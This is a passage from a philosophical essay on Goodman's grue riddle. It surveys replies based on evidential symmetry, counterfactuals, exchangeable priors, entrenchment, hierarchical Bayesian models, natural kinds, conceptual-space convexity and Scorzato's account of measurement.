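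- If the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, it does not also favour the second over the first. Some pairs may have no ranking at all.
- The relation is substantive, meaning that it sometimes holds when the evidence and the two hypotheses are logically independent. Otherwise it would add nothing to deduction.
- There are adequate languages, with enough structure to express whatever matters to the comparison. Any language at least as expressive as an adequate one is also adequate.
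- The relation treats predicates identically. If swapping predicates in some adequate language turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the content of the evidence unchanged, the evidence favours neither.

In a simple example of such a swap, the evidence is "Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue", and the hypotheses are "The next one is green" and "The next one is grue". Exchanging "green" and "grue" exchanges the hypotheses but does not change the evidence.

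Titelbaum proves that no relation of evidential support can be substantive and also treat all predicates the same. Given any evidence and hypotheses without special logical connections, he constructs an adequate language in which such a swap is possible. His languages are finite, so the result does not depend on peculiarities of infinite sets. It also applies beyond formal theories like Carnap's. An expert who relies on trained intuition to make judgements that go beyond deduction must also favour some properties over others before seeing the evidence.

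Using science to decide which properties deserve this favour also requires a bias from the start. A procedure that works out a list of good properties from the evidence and then compares two hypotheses is, as a whole, still a way of getting from evidence to a verdict, so the theorem applies to it too. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that facts about microstructure could justify the preference for green from the evidence alone, but not for Sober, who doesn't think they could.

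Titelbaum discusses two ways to keep an objective relation between evidence and what it favours. People might know without evidence which properties to favour, or the relation might exist although nobody can tell when it holds. He would rather give up the objective relation and say that what a body of evidence favours depends partly on the person who has it. This is a large concession, because two people with the same evidence could then reasonably disagree. The theorem doesn't entail his view, but the alternatives look hard to defend.

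### What an examined emerald would have been

People can still have good reasons to reject "grue" if they may draw on their other beliefs. In 1975 Frank Jackson found such a reason in how people came by their sample. Someone who has seen only boiled lobsters should not conclude that the lobsters in the sea are red, because the ones they saw would not have been red if nobody had boiled them. *Counterfactuals and Grue* (Warren 2021) examines this strategy, which relies on counterfactuals, or claims about what would have been the case. If nobody had examined an examined emerald, it would still have been green but would not have been grue, since a green stone that nobody examines before t is bleen. The examined emeralds are grue only because they were examined, just as the boiled lobsters are red only because they were boiled, so the sample is good for projecting "green" to unexamined stones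 but not "grue". The reply is attractive because people already follow the same rule for lobsters.

Peter Godfrey-Smith developed the idea in *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003) by connecting it to how scientists collect data. A researcher who wants to generalize from a sample must make sure that collecting the sample did not produce the property under study. Jackson's condition concerns what people know about their sample, whereas Godfrey-Smith's concerns whether the counterfactuals are true, so a person could be entitled to project "green" without ever having thought about unexamined emeralds.

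A grue speaker can dispute the counterfactuals. She may hold that this emerald would still have been grue if nobody had examined it, which in our terms means it would have been blue. Nobody can check by looking, because looking at the emerald is a way of examining it. Warren calls this the challenge of counterfactual symmetry, and asks whether we can answer it without assuming what she denies.

We disbelieve her because light reflects from a stone in the same way whether or not a gemologist has seen it, and no known process would turn a stone blue because nobody had examined it. But people learned these facts by induction. Goodman thought that the problem of counterfactuals and the riddle were fundamentally the same, because to say what would have happened, one must already have chosen which generalizations to rely on. Jackson set that worry aside as part of Hume's old problem. This seems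 fair if his condition is taken to explain which inductions we accept, not to prove that we are right to accept them.

### Random samples and the order of the stones

Fitelson remarked in 2008 that a low prior for all-grue can look like mere prejudice expressed mathematically. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth tries to justify the low prior by turning the point about samples into a limit on priors. Suppose you are about to examine two emeralds in random order, and you learn that one is green and the other blue. You have no reason to expect the green one first. More generally, if the order is random and a stone's colour is independent of its place in the order, then any two sequences with the same number of green stones and the same number of blue stones are equally probable. Statisticians call a prior with this property exchangeable.

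All-grue requires one particular arrangement, with all the green stones before all the blue ones. If there are ten stones and t falls after the fifth, there are 252 ways to arrange five green and five blue, so the prior of all-grue is at most 1/252. With fifty stones and t still after the fifth, the limit is 1/2,118,760. All-green has no such limit because it has only one arrangement.

The grue speaker will want to make her own prior exchangeable over grue and bleen, which would put the same limit on all-green. Neth replies that random order does not justify this. Suppose you will observe two emeralds, one before t and one after, and you think they are both blue with probability 0.6 and both green with probability 0.4. If they are blue, the first is bleen and the second is grue. If they are green, the first is grue and the second is bleen. Either way there is one of each, and the bleen one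 comes first with probability 0.6. So being grue is not independent of the order, even when the order is random.

She can still insist that grue is independent of the order and green is not. Then she must believe that a stone's colour is evidence of when somebody will pick it out of a random sequence, which Neth compares to believing in magic. She would be disagreeing with us about emeralds, not just using different words. I think this is the best reason probability theory offers for a low prior on the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, but it assumes that colour is independent of order, and Neth leaves open what could justify that assumption.

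Real emeralds are also not a random sample, since miners reach some deposits before others. And an exchangeable prior is unsuitable for some subjects because it ignores order. Someone who used it for the machine in Goodman's 1946 paper could never learn that every third ball is red.

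## Entrenchment: projecting the predicates that have been projected before

In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman proposed to solve the riddle by consulting the record of past predictions, without using priors or a test of definitions. People have often projected "green", about leaves and frogs as well as emeralds, but have hardly ever projected "grue". Goodman called this history a predicate's entrenchment, and used it to choose between hypotheses that fit the same observations but conflict about new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Hume's appeal to habit, since both describe how people actually make predictions and offer no further guarantee.

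### The rules of projection

The rules apply to hypotheses of the form "All Fs are G". They begin with the evidence available at the time:

- A hypothesis is supported if somebody has examined an F and found it to be G.
- It is violated if somebody has examined an F and found it not to be G.
- It is exhausted if no unexamined Fs remain, so that it no longer predicts anything.

Entrenchment matters only when two supported, unviolated and unexhausted hypotheses conflict. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, explains how it breaks the tie. One hypothesis overrides another if its predicate in one position (F or G) is much better entrenched and its predicate in the other position is at least as well entrenched. Every hypothesis then belongs to one of three classes:

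- Projectible hypotheses are supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with them is overridden.
- Unprojectible hypotheses are unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden.
- Nonprojectible hypotheses are supported, unviolated, unexhausted and not overridden, but they conflict with another hypothesis of which the same is true.

On the last day of 2035, the rules deal with the emeralds as follows.

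1. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" both have many positive instances and no negative ones, and there are emeralds left to examine.
2. They conflict, because they predict different colours for the emeralds that people will first examine in 2036.
3. Both have "emerald" in the F position, so neither has an advantage there. In the G position, "green" is much better entrenched than "grue".
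4. "All emeralds are green" therefore overrides "All emeralds are grue", which makes the grue hypothesis unprojectible. The green hypothesis overrides versions of grue with other dates in the same way, so it is projectible.

"All emeralds are blue" never gets as far as the comparison, because the first green emerald violated it.

Two conflicting hypotheses with equally good records can both be nonprojectible. Suppose every raven examined so far was black, every albino bird examined was white, and there are albino ravens that nobody has examined. "All ravens are black" and "All albino birds are white" then conflict. If "raven" and "albino bird" are about equally entrenched, neither hypothesis overrides the other, and we cannot use the rules to predict an albino raven's colour.

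Entrenchment is different from familiarity. Philosophers have written the word "grue" many times since 1954, but they were discussing the predicate, not using it to predict blue emeralds, so these uses don't count toward its entrenchment. Goodman admitted that the line between projecting a predicate and merely using it is inexact.

Goodman relies on a historical record rather than some feature of the predicates themselves, and Dorst finds his reason in his reply to Barker and Achinstein's painting test. Goodman pointed out that a single picture could use black-and-white cross-hatching to represent grue. If his opponents ruled this out as a nonstandard way of making pictures, they would be relying on custom, and they could have relied on the custom of using "green" and "blue" in the first place. Dorst thinks the reply generalizes, because one can interpret the words of any proposed test for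 good predicates in a nonstandard way that lets "grue" pass. If only the customary interpretation excludes "grue", Goodman will say that custom separates "green" from "grue".

### How a new predicate gets a record

Strictly speaking, entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate applies to. The German word "grün" is as well entrenched as "green" if it applies to the same things, and so is any newly invented word for them. A short, pleasant word for the grue things would be no better entrenched than "grue", because hardly anyone has made predictions about that class under any name.

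A predicate can also inherit entrenchment from a related one. In Goodman's example, someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. Nobody has ever projected "marble in the new bag", and one draw would normally tell her little about the other marbles. But she has good reason to expect them to be black, because each bag so far has held marbles of only one colour.

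Goodman called "Every bag in the stack is uniform in colour" an overhypothesis of "All marbles in the new bag are black". Its predicates apply to classes of the things that the lower hypothesis is about. "Bag in the stack" applies to the marbles in the new bag as a group, and "uniform in colour" applies to the black things as a group. Goodman called these predicates the parents of the lower ones. A new predicate inherits some entrenchment from a well-entrenched parent, and a well-supported overhypothesis makes the hypotheses under it more credible. The broader hypothesis in the copper example, about materials and conductivity, is also an overhypothesis.

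### Counterexamples and new scientific terms

Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argued that the theory fails to solve the riddle. He gave two kinds of counterexample, one against the theory as a whole and the other against particular essential parts of it. Robert Ackermann answered him in 1966, and Kahane (1967) replied. Zabludowski published further attacks between 1974 and 1982, which Goodman and Joseph Ullian tried to rebut. Creath, in *A Query on Entrenchment*, credits Goodman and his associates with an ingenious defence but thinks an obstacle to applying the theory remains.

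Goodman's example of the third sons shows how hard it is to make the rules fit every case. Suppose five of the twenty men in a room have said that they are third sons. The hypothesis "All men now in this room are third sons" is then supported, unviolated and unexhausted. Grue-like rivals, such as "All men now in this room are third sons if asked before noon and second sons otherwise", have less entrenched predicates. The hypothesis is therefore projectible unless a well-entrenched rival conflicts with it, even though Goodman introduced it as a typical accidental generalization.

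Goodman could answer that projectibility comes in degrees and that overhypotheses affect the degree. "Every roomful of men is uniform in birth order" is false of nearly every room, so it does not make the third-son hypothesis more projectible, whereas what people know about other materials makes the copper hypothesis much more projectible. This answer is reasonable, but it means the three classes do not separate lawlike from accidental generalizations without overhypotheses.

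Goodman's rules favour old predicates but still allow science to introduce new ones, such as "electron", which had no record of projection when physicists first used it. He thought that excluding all unfamiliar predicates would be intolerable. A hypothesis with a new predicate is overridden only if it conflicts with a hypothesis whose predicates are better entrenched. A new predicate may also apply to a class that is already entrenched, or inherit entrenchment from a parent predicate.

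A difficulty remains with new predicates that do conflict with old ones. Suppose a block always stretches a certain spring by six centimetres in a laboratory on Earth. One hypothesis is that it stretches the spring by six centimetres everywhere, and another is that the stretch is six centimetres multiplied by the ratio of local gravity to gravity in the laboratory. Both hypotheses fit every test so far, but they give different predictions for the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong and the block will stretch the spring by only about one centimetre. "Stretches the spring by six centimetres" is the more ordinary predicate, but the newer and clumsier one gives the right prediction.

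Goodman could say that the newer predicate inherits entrenchment from the theory of gravitation, which physicists had already used successfully to predict the orbits of planets. A physicist would probably defend it the same way. But Goodman compares entrenchment only roughly, so it is hard to say when inherited entrenchment should outweigh centuries of ordinary use.

### Whether a record of use can justify anything

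Many philosophers object that Goodman describes which predictions people make but does not show whether they are justified. Dorst thinks this is why philosophers have seldom taken the theory seriously. Goodman would reject the distinction between description and justification, because he thought a rule of induction could have no justification beyond fitting the inductions people accept.

Goodman (1984) states the view in terms of categories, or ways of sorting things. A valid induction requires the right categories as well as the right relations between sentences. Categories are neither true nor false, and a category is right, roughly, because people have adopted it in their inductive practice. He describes entrenchment as the result of "inertia modified by invention", and adds that for his purpose it doesn't matter why some categories became entrenched and others did not. The rightness of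 a category, he writes, "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment". By this standard, a child gets the right categories by learning the usage of the people around her, and a language model gets them by learning the usage in human text.

Most people would reverse this order and say that "green" became entrenched because it was already a good category, perhaps because human eyes evolved to find green things similar. To see why the order matters, suppose another community has projected "grue" for centuries. By Goodman's rules, each community's induction about emeralds is valid within its own practice. Yet we expect the first emerald of 2036 to be green and they expect it to be blue, so at most one community will be right. Goodman can accept this, because he held that a valid induction may lead from true premises to a false conclusion. But his theory gives neither community any reason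 to think that the other is more likely to be wrong.

This is a serious limitation if solving the riddle requires a reason to expect green emeralds. It is not a failure by Goodman's own standards, since he thought Hume had shown that nobody could give such a reason. His rules are therefore best judged as a description of good inductive practice, and they correctly describe that practice in the emerald case, where we project "green" rather than "grue".

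Dorst argues that even the description faces a problem if one shares Goodman's way of thinking. He compares the riddle with a puzzle about meaning from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the puzzle, a function called "quus" gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" she always meant quus, so to be consistent she should answer 5. All her past sums fit both functions. She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can interpret "count" in an equally odd way that also fits her past uses of the word.

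The same doubt arises about "green", because everything that people examined and correctly called green before 2036 was also grue. Their record of use fits the class of grue things as well as the class of green things, although we naturally say they were projecting the green class. Because entrenchment belongs to classes, Goodman must know which class people were projecting before he can say which is entrenched. Dorst concludes that, on Goodman's assumptions, it is no easier to find out which classes are entrenched than to find out which classes matter in nature.

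One can reply that speakers simply mean green by "green". That is surely true, but it relies on a fact about meaning that goes beyond the list of past uses. Someone who accepts such facts can keep the rules of projection, but it is then less clear why she should follow Goodman in rejecting facts about which classes matter in nature. Dorst leaves open whether we should share Goodman's assumptions.

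### Fodor and Putnam on innate orderings

A record of projections must also begin somewhere. An infant has never projected anything, so she can't consult her own record to decide between "green" and "grue", and she can't learn from her parents' record until she can generalize from the words they use. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that people think in an inborn "language of thought", took the riddle to support innateness:

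1. Any finite set of observations fits many hypotheses that disagree about new cases.
2. A learner who settles on one of them must therefore rank some hypotheses above others in a way that the observations do not determine.
3. She could learn such a ranking only by generalizing from other observations, which would require an earlier ranking.
4. So some ordering of hypotheses must be innate.

Putnam denied that innate orderings of hypotheses follow from Goodman's argument. The argument is strong if "innate ordering" means only that a learner needs some bias before she has any data, and Titelbaum's theorem supports a similar conclusion about evidence. But the argument is far from showing that people are born with a complete ranking of predicates, with "green" above "grue", since a learner could instead begin with a few crude tendencies and a way of revising them.

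Entrenchment can move a ranking far from its starting point. "Conducts electricity" had no record of projection in 1600 and is well entrenched now, because of experiments and theories that no infant is born knowing. Fodor could answer that whatever determines how a ranking changes must be innate or depend on something that is. This is fair, but the disagreement is then about how much a learner needs at the start, which the riddle alone does not settle.

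### Learning what kind of bag to expect

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how a program could learn an overhypothesis by ordinary probability theory. They use "overhypothesis" more broadly than Goodman did, for any abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers. Their model of the marbles has three levels:

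- The lowest level describes each bag by its proportion of black marbles.
- The middle level describes the whole stack with two numbers. One, β, is the average proportion of black marbles across bags. The other, α, describes how mixed the bags are. If α is small, each bag is nearly all one colour. If α is large, every bag has close to the average mixture.
- The top level is a prior over α and β, which the modeller fixes in advance.

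Suppose the learner draws one black marble from a new bag. For given values of α and β, the probability that the next marble from that bag is black is

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

Before any bags are observed, the model's expected values are about 1 for α and about 0.5 for β. These values alone give a probability of (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.

Suppose the learner has already drawn twenty marbles from each of twenty bags, and that ten gave only black marbles and ten only white. With β at 0.5, the chance that a bag gives twenty marbles of one colour is about 0.25 if α is 1 and about 0.97 if α is 0.02. Each uniform bag therefore favours the smaller α by a factor of nearly 4, and all twenty together by a factor of about 500 billion. If α is 0.02, the formula gives (0.01 + 1) / 1.02, or about 0.99, for the next marble from the new bag.

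Kemp and colleagues report the same two figures. Their full model, which averages over the possible values of α and β, predicts that 99% of the marbles in the new bag will be black. A version that keeps α and β fixed predicts only 75%, because earlier bags do not affect its prediction for a new one.

The model can also learn that one draw is a poor guide to the rest of a bag. If the earlier bags were all mixed, with about a quarter of the marbles black, it infers that α is large. With α at 10 and β at 0.25, for instance, drawing one black marble raises the probability that the next is black only from 0.25 to about 0.32.

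The model usually learns more about α from observations spread across many bags than from many marbles drawn from a few bags. If 64 marbles are drawn from uniform bags, the evidence that bags in general are uniform is strongest when two marbles come from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 marbles from each of two bags gives a lot of information about those bags but little about others. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags gives no information about α, since a single marble cannot show whether a bag is mixed.

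People make similar inferences. In 1983, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe were brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, and often explained that members of a tribe are alike in skin colour but vary in weight. The model reproduces this difference after observing twenty other tribes in which skin colour is uniform and obesity varies.

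Kemp and colleagues also applied the model to an experiment by Linda Smith and colleagues on how children learn words. Over eight weeks, 17-month-olds learned names for four kinds of object from two examples of each that shared a shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The researchers then showed them a new object with a new name and asked which other object was of the same kind. The children chose the one with the matching shape 70% of the time, or 65% in a repeat, although children of that age do not normally favour shape in this test. The model also learns to prefer shape from these eight objects. It matches the results less well for another group of children, who saw the same pairs without names and did not extend the preference to new kinds. The model predicts that they would have done so, provided they understood which objects belonged together.

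The marble model gives a precise version of inherited support, but it bases that support on how the marbles turned out, whereas Goodman's entrenchment depends on how often people have projected a predicate. A community that kept projecting a useless category would entrench it, while the model would learn from the mixed bags that the category was a poor guide. The model therefore better answers the objection that a record of use alone justifies nothing.

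The modeller must still supply the prior at the top level, though the general pattern of predictions does not depend much on its exact value. The modeller also specifies which marbles came from the same bag, which features to record and which values each feature can take. For example, the program can respond sensibly to a green marble after data on only black and white ones only if green is already included as a possible colour. Kemp and colleagues accept that some overhypotheses must be innate, and they suggest adding levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate.

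The riddle returns in the choice of features. Suppose the bags hold green and blue stones. After twenty uniform bags, the learner draws one green stone from a new bag on the last day of 2035. If the program records stones as green or blue, it gives a probability of 0.99 that the next stone from that bag will be green. If it records them as grue or bleen, all its counts are the same, and it gives a probability of 0.99 that the next stone will be grue, which means blue for a stone first examined in 2036. The modeller could let the program consider both ways of recording stones, but both would fit every observation before 2036 equally well, so the program would need a prior that favoured green and blue.

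## Natural kinds, similarity and what can be measured

The program that learned about bags of stones made opposite predictions for 2036 depending on whether the modeller recorded the stones as green and blue or as grue and bleen. Most people would say that green and blue are already in the stones, and that grue and bleen are not. W. V. Quine tried to explain this difference through the similarities that animals notice, David Lewis through the properties that physics describes, and Peter Gärdenfors through the geometry of concepts. Luigi Scorzato later connected Gärdenfors's idea with measurement.

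### Quine on kinds and similarity

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is and not only how people choose to sort it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the chemical elements as the usual example. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine proposed that projectible predicates are the ones that pick out kinds.

Quine started from another puzzle about confirmation, which Hempel had raised. A green leaf is neither black nor a raven, so it is an instance of "All non-black things are non-ravens". That generalization is logically equivalent to "All ravens are black", so the leaf seems to confirm the claim about ravens too. Quine answered that "raven" and "black" are projectible but "non-raven" and "non-black" are not. Leaves, shoes and clouds are all non-ravens, but they do not form a kind. Grue things do not form a kind either, so "grue" is not projectible.

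Similarity seems to distinguish a kind from a mere collection, but it is hard to say what similarity consists in. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue.

Counting shared properties does not measure similarity if every set of things corresponds to a property. For example, if there are only four things, the green emeralds A and B and the blue sapphires C and D, then A and B share four sets: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. Every other pair, including A and C, also shares four sets. With n things, any pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² sets. The physicist Satosi Watanabe called this result the ugly duckling theorem, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

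One could count only the sets that are kinds, and say that A is more similar to B than to C if A and B share more kinds. This gives sensible answers if there are finitely many kinds and we already know what they are. But then similarity cannot tell us which sets are kinds, so Quine considered definitions that go the other way:

- **A model and a contrast.** Choose a typical red thing and something that is not red, and let the red things be whatever is more similar to the typical one than the contrasting one is. If the typical thing is a red pepper and the contrast is an orange, a yellow pepper gets in because of its shape, and a red fire engine probably does not.
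- **Mutual similarity.** Let a kind be a set whose members are more similar to one another than any outsider is to all of them. Carnap had suggested something along these lines, and Goodman found a counterexample. Take everything that has at least two of the features red, round and wooden.

Goodman's set satisfies the second definition because any two members have at least one of the three features in common. An outsider has at most one of the features, so there is always some type of member that shares none with it. A yellow rubber ball, for instance, is round but neither red nor wooden, so it shares none of the features with a red wooden cube. But nobody would call the set a kind, because it contains yellow croquet balls and red rubber balls but leaves out yellow rubber balls.

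Quine concluded that similarity and kind vary together but that neither defines the other. Anyone who changes her mind about which things are similar will also re-sort them into kinds. He argued that some of people's sense of similarity must be innate, because an animal to which every stimulus seemed equally like every other could never form a habit. An animal that has been rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle.

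### What natural selection could have favoured

Quine calls the animal sense of similarity "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection", to the extent that it fits regularities in nature and makes simple predictions succeed (quoted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). On this account, animals that grouped things unhelpfully made worse predictions and left fewer descendants.

People also revise the sense of similarity they are born with. A whale looks like a fish, but biologists group it with mammals, a grouping that tells them more about how it breathes and feeds its young. Colour also loses much of its importance through such revision. *Simple Colours* (2009) quotes Quine's remark that colour is "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". So for Quine, "green" is a good predicate for a foraging animal, but physics doesn't need it.

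The theory of evolution rests on induction itself, so appealing to it looks circular. *Natural kinds* (2016), a course handout on the essay, explains that Quine expected this objection. He thought nobody could demand a standard for induction from outside science. But we can ask how humans came to form better-than-average expectations, and biology can answer that.

This is a fair reply to a general sceptic about induction, but Goodman's problem is more specific. Even someone who trusts evolutionary theory can ask which sense of similarity the theory implies we have. Selection cannot yet have acted against a colour sense that will switch in 2036, as the case of the berry-eating animals showed.

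Selection explains why people agree on "green" and how a child learns the usual meaning of the word from a few samples, but it does not distinguish green from a grue whose switch date is still in the future. Selection could already have removed animals whose grue-like concepts had earlier switch dates. That is evidence against later dates only under a prior that treats the possible dates alike, and a grue speaker will have a different prior.

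### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis located the difference in the properties themselves, whether or not any animal notices them. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he accepted that there is a property for every set of things, however miscellaneous, so he counted grue as a property. But he thought a small minority of properties are perfectly natural. Things that share a perfectly natural property really resemble one another in that respect, and the basic laws of nature concern such properties. The likely examples come from physics, such as mass and electric charge.

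Other properties are less natural the more complicated it is to define them from the perfectly natural ones. Green is far from perfectly natural, since defining it requires a great deal about light and surfaces (and perhaps eyes). Defining grue requires all that for both green and blue, plus a date, so grue is less natural than green. A grue speaker can still define "green" from "grue", but on Lewis's view the world determines where definitions should start. Lewis therefore rejects the third premise of the symmetry argument, that no neutral fact determines which words to take as basic.

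Lewis also used natural properties to explain what people mean. Unless we have reason not to, we should interpret someone as believing that things are green rather than grue. He treats Kripke's puzzle about "plus" the same way, because addition is a more natural function than quus. If Lewis is right, Goodman's record of past projections does favour the class of green things, but only given a distinction between more and less natural properties, which Goodman rejected.

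Lewis expected physics to discover which properties are perfectly natural, but physicists use induction. A physics with grue-like versions of charge and mass would fit every experiment before 2036 as well as the usual one does. In a related complaint about natural kinds, Scorzato finds it exceedingly difficult to say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except by pointing out that our best theories mention quarks. If that is the only reason, we cannot use naturalness to decide which theories to accept.

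Eli Hirsch, in *Dividing Reality* (1993), asked what would be wrong with using a language that divides the world strangely but can express everything ours can. Suppose a language has no word for green or for circular, but has "gricular" for things that are green or circular, and "grincular" for things that are green or not circular. Its speakers can still report that an emerald is green by calling it both gricular and grincular. Anything that is both must be green, since otherwise it would have to be circular and not circular.

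These speakers say nothing false and can make every prediction we can. They may even expect emeralds to stay green, in which case they differ from us only in their choice of words. So odd vocabulary and odd induction are separate, although people usually learn them together. English speakers would find the language cumbersome, but its speakers would find English cumbersome too, since they need three words to say "green".

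Believers in natural properties usually hold that a language with words like "grue" is worse than ours because its words do not match the natural divisions. In "Realism and the Absence of Value" (2018), Shamik Dasgupta questioned why that should matter. Even if green is natural and grue is not, a grue speaker can coin the word "natural*" for a standard on which grue does well and green does badly, and describe the world in natural* terms. Each language then meets its own speakers' standard, and believers in natural properties must explain why ours is the one worth meeting. Defining "natural" as "worth using in a theory" would not help, because that leaves open whether any property is natural. Dasgupta examined several possible explanations and found none that worked, which he took as a reason to return to a view closer to Goodman's.

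A defender of Lewis can answer that the laws of nature concern natural properties, so people who project those properties will make true predictions. That would be an excellent reason to care which properties are natural. But the answer assumes that regularities in natural properties will continue after 2035, and that charge is natural and its grue-like rival is not. The fact Lewis describes would make us right to project "green" if it holds, but we still have to rely on induction to conclude that it does.

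### A planet where diamonds are grue

Even if some properties are more natural than others, the useful ones might vary from place to place. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, invented a planet called Chiron Beta Prime to make this point. It has several small green suns that are always visible and a large blue sun that rises and sets. Emeralds always glow green and sapphires always glow blue. Diamonds glow green when only the green suns are up and blue when the blue sun is also up.

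The inhabitants call diamonds grue and use the word every day. Because they know that diamonds are grue, they can easily identify a grue stone by testing its hardness, without knowing the time or seeing the stone's colour. "Bleen" seems absurd to them. On a second planet, Pholus Delta Secundus, the large sun is green and the small ones are blue, so the inhabitants find "bleen" useful and "grue" absurd.

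The same physics holds on both planets and on Earth, so this example does not show that naturalness is relative to a world. The inhabitants use "grue" for the tendency to reflect both green and blue light, which is roughly what we call white. The match is not exact, because a stone that reflected green and blue but not red would also count as grue, and only a red lamp would show the difference. Their lighting gives them a reason to have a short word for this tendency, but it does not change the tendency.

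Armstrong's other example is a weighted sum of an object's speed squared, a term involving the inverse of its height above the centre of the Earth, its temperature, and several terms for its composition. This sounds more artificial than grue, but something like it is energy, one of the most useful quantities in physics. If the height term used the inverse cube of the height instead, the sum would be useless unless space had five dimensions. Here usefulness does depend on the laws of nature, as Lewis would expect.

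Biologists also encounter grue-like properties. The blog post *Phylogeny induction and the straight rule of homology* describes groups of lizards in which every species reproduces sexually until one begins to reproduce without males. Whales are mammals, a class defined partly by four limbs and hair, but they lost their hind legs and most of their hair. According to the post, such cases cause biologists little trouble. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, is more sceptical. Some classes matter because of how organisms function and others because of how they evolved, and he doubts that anyone can say in general which classes are natural without reference to some purpose.

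None of these examples is quite Goodman's grue. The inhabitants of Chiron Beta Prime have watched the blue sun rise many times, and biologists find out about an asexual lizard by looking at it. Both groups have observations from each side of the change, while the gemologist in December 2035 has them from only one side.

Swinburne pointed out that, on Earth, we can tell that a stone is green without knowing the time, but we normally need to know the time to tell that it is grue. This difference also depends on circumstances that someone could change. Armstrong imagines a person or a powerful AI that hides everything in boxes, smashes the clocks and installs detectors for "currently bleen". It would then be easier to learn that a thing is currently bleen than that it is blue.

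### Convex regions

Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical test for natural properties in 1990. He represents concepts in a conceptual space, whose dimensions are ways things can differ, such as hue, brightness or weight. A property is a region of this space, and natural properties are the convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a filled circle but not a crescent.

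To apply this to emeralds, let one dimension be the wavelength of the light a stone reflects and the other the date it is first examined. Suppose for simplicity that green runs from 520 to 560 nanometres and blue from 440 to 480. Green is then convex, because it is a single vertical strip that covers all dates. Grue is the green strip before t and the blue strip from t onwards. A stone at 530 nanometres first examined in 2030 is grue, and so is one at 470 nanometres first examined in 2042. The point halfway between them, 500 nanometres in 2036, is neither green nor blue, so grue is not convex.

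The grue speaker can change the dimensions. Let a stone's "grue number" be its wavelength in nanometres if somebody first examined it before t, and 1,000 minus its wavelength otherwise. A blue stone of 470 nanometres first examined in 2042 has a grue number of 530. A stone is grue exactly when its grue number is between 520 and 560, whatever the date, so grue is now a convex strip, while green splits in two at t. Convexity therefore separates green from grue only if something favours wavelength over grue numbers as a dimension.

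### An error box that splits in two

Scorzato thinks measurement favours wavelength. He applies convexity only to quantities that people measure directly, and only to the small range of uncertainty around each result. He therefore doesn't have to defend the claim that every natural property is convex, which some critics reject.

He postulates that a single direct measurement always gives a central value and a convex set of possible values around it, which he calls an error box. For a thermometer, the set might be 20 ± 1 degrees. Two measurements or a calculation could give "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees", but a single thermometer reading never does. The postulate is a condition that a quantity must meet for a theory to treat it as directly measurable, not a definition of direct measurement.

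Suppose someone first examines an emerald at midnight as 2036 begins. Her instrument measures a wavelength of 530 ± 5 nanometres, and her clock is accurate to within a minute. The table shows what she knows.

| If the examination was in | Wavelength | Grue number |
|---|---|---|
| the minute before t | 525–535 | 525–535 |
| the minute after t | 525–535 | 465–475 |

The possibilities form a single rectangle in wavelength and time, 10 nanometres wide and two minutes long, but two separate rectangles in grue number and time, each one minute long. As expected, the second description does not have the form of a direct measurement, because she measured colour and time and then calculated the grue number.

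Simplifying the second description to a single box would make her report less accurate than her instruments. One large box from 465 to 535 would cover both pieces, but only a seventh of its area is consistent with her readings. If she drew a box around just one piece, she would be claiming to know whether the examination took place before or after midnight.

This loss is confined to midnight on one day, but Scorzato's second example, which resembles Blackburn's tray of emeralds, describes a more common situation. In 2050 somebody finds a drawer of green emeralds with no record of when anyone first examined them. Each stone again has two possible grue numbers, and better clocks will not help. The problem here is practical, since people do not record the first examination of every stone because they have never had a use for such a record.

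### Building a grue detector

Scorzato argues that people have great freedom over which words to treat as basic, but much less over what they can measure directly. A natural objection is that someone might build an instrument that measures grue directly. Putnam's instrument, which has a clock inside, measures grue only indirectly, by combining measurements of colour and time. Scorzato agrees that grue is observable in this indirect way, and thinks earlier philosophers were wrong to deny it.

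He considers two ways a grue speaker could proceed. She could secretly measure colour and time, convert the results and present them as direct readings. Her error boxes would still split around t, and altering them to hide the split would make them inaccurate. Alternatively, she could build a real grue detector, which is easy if she accepts large error boxes. To make one as precise as an ordinary colorimeter, she would have to postulate new laws of electrodynamics and a new observable quantity.

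A gemologist who accepts Goodman's rival hypothesis needs wavelength as well as her new quantity, because the hypothesis concerns only emeralds and she still expects leaves and traffic lights to be green after t. Scorzato thinks that if the gemologist instead expected every green thing to become blue and every blue thing green, she would only have renamed the colours. This is close to Norton's point about changing the whole of science. The grue hypothesis therefore needs an extra quantity, and the next step is to count such extras in a way that does not depend on the language.

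### Epistemic complexity

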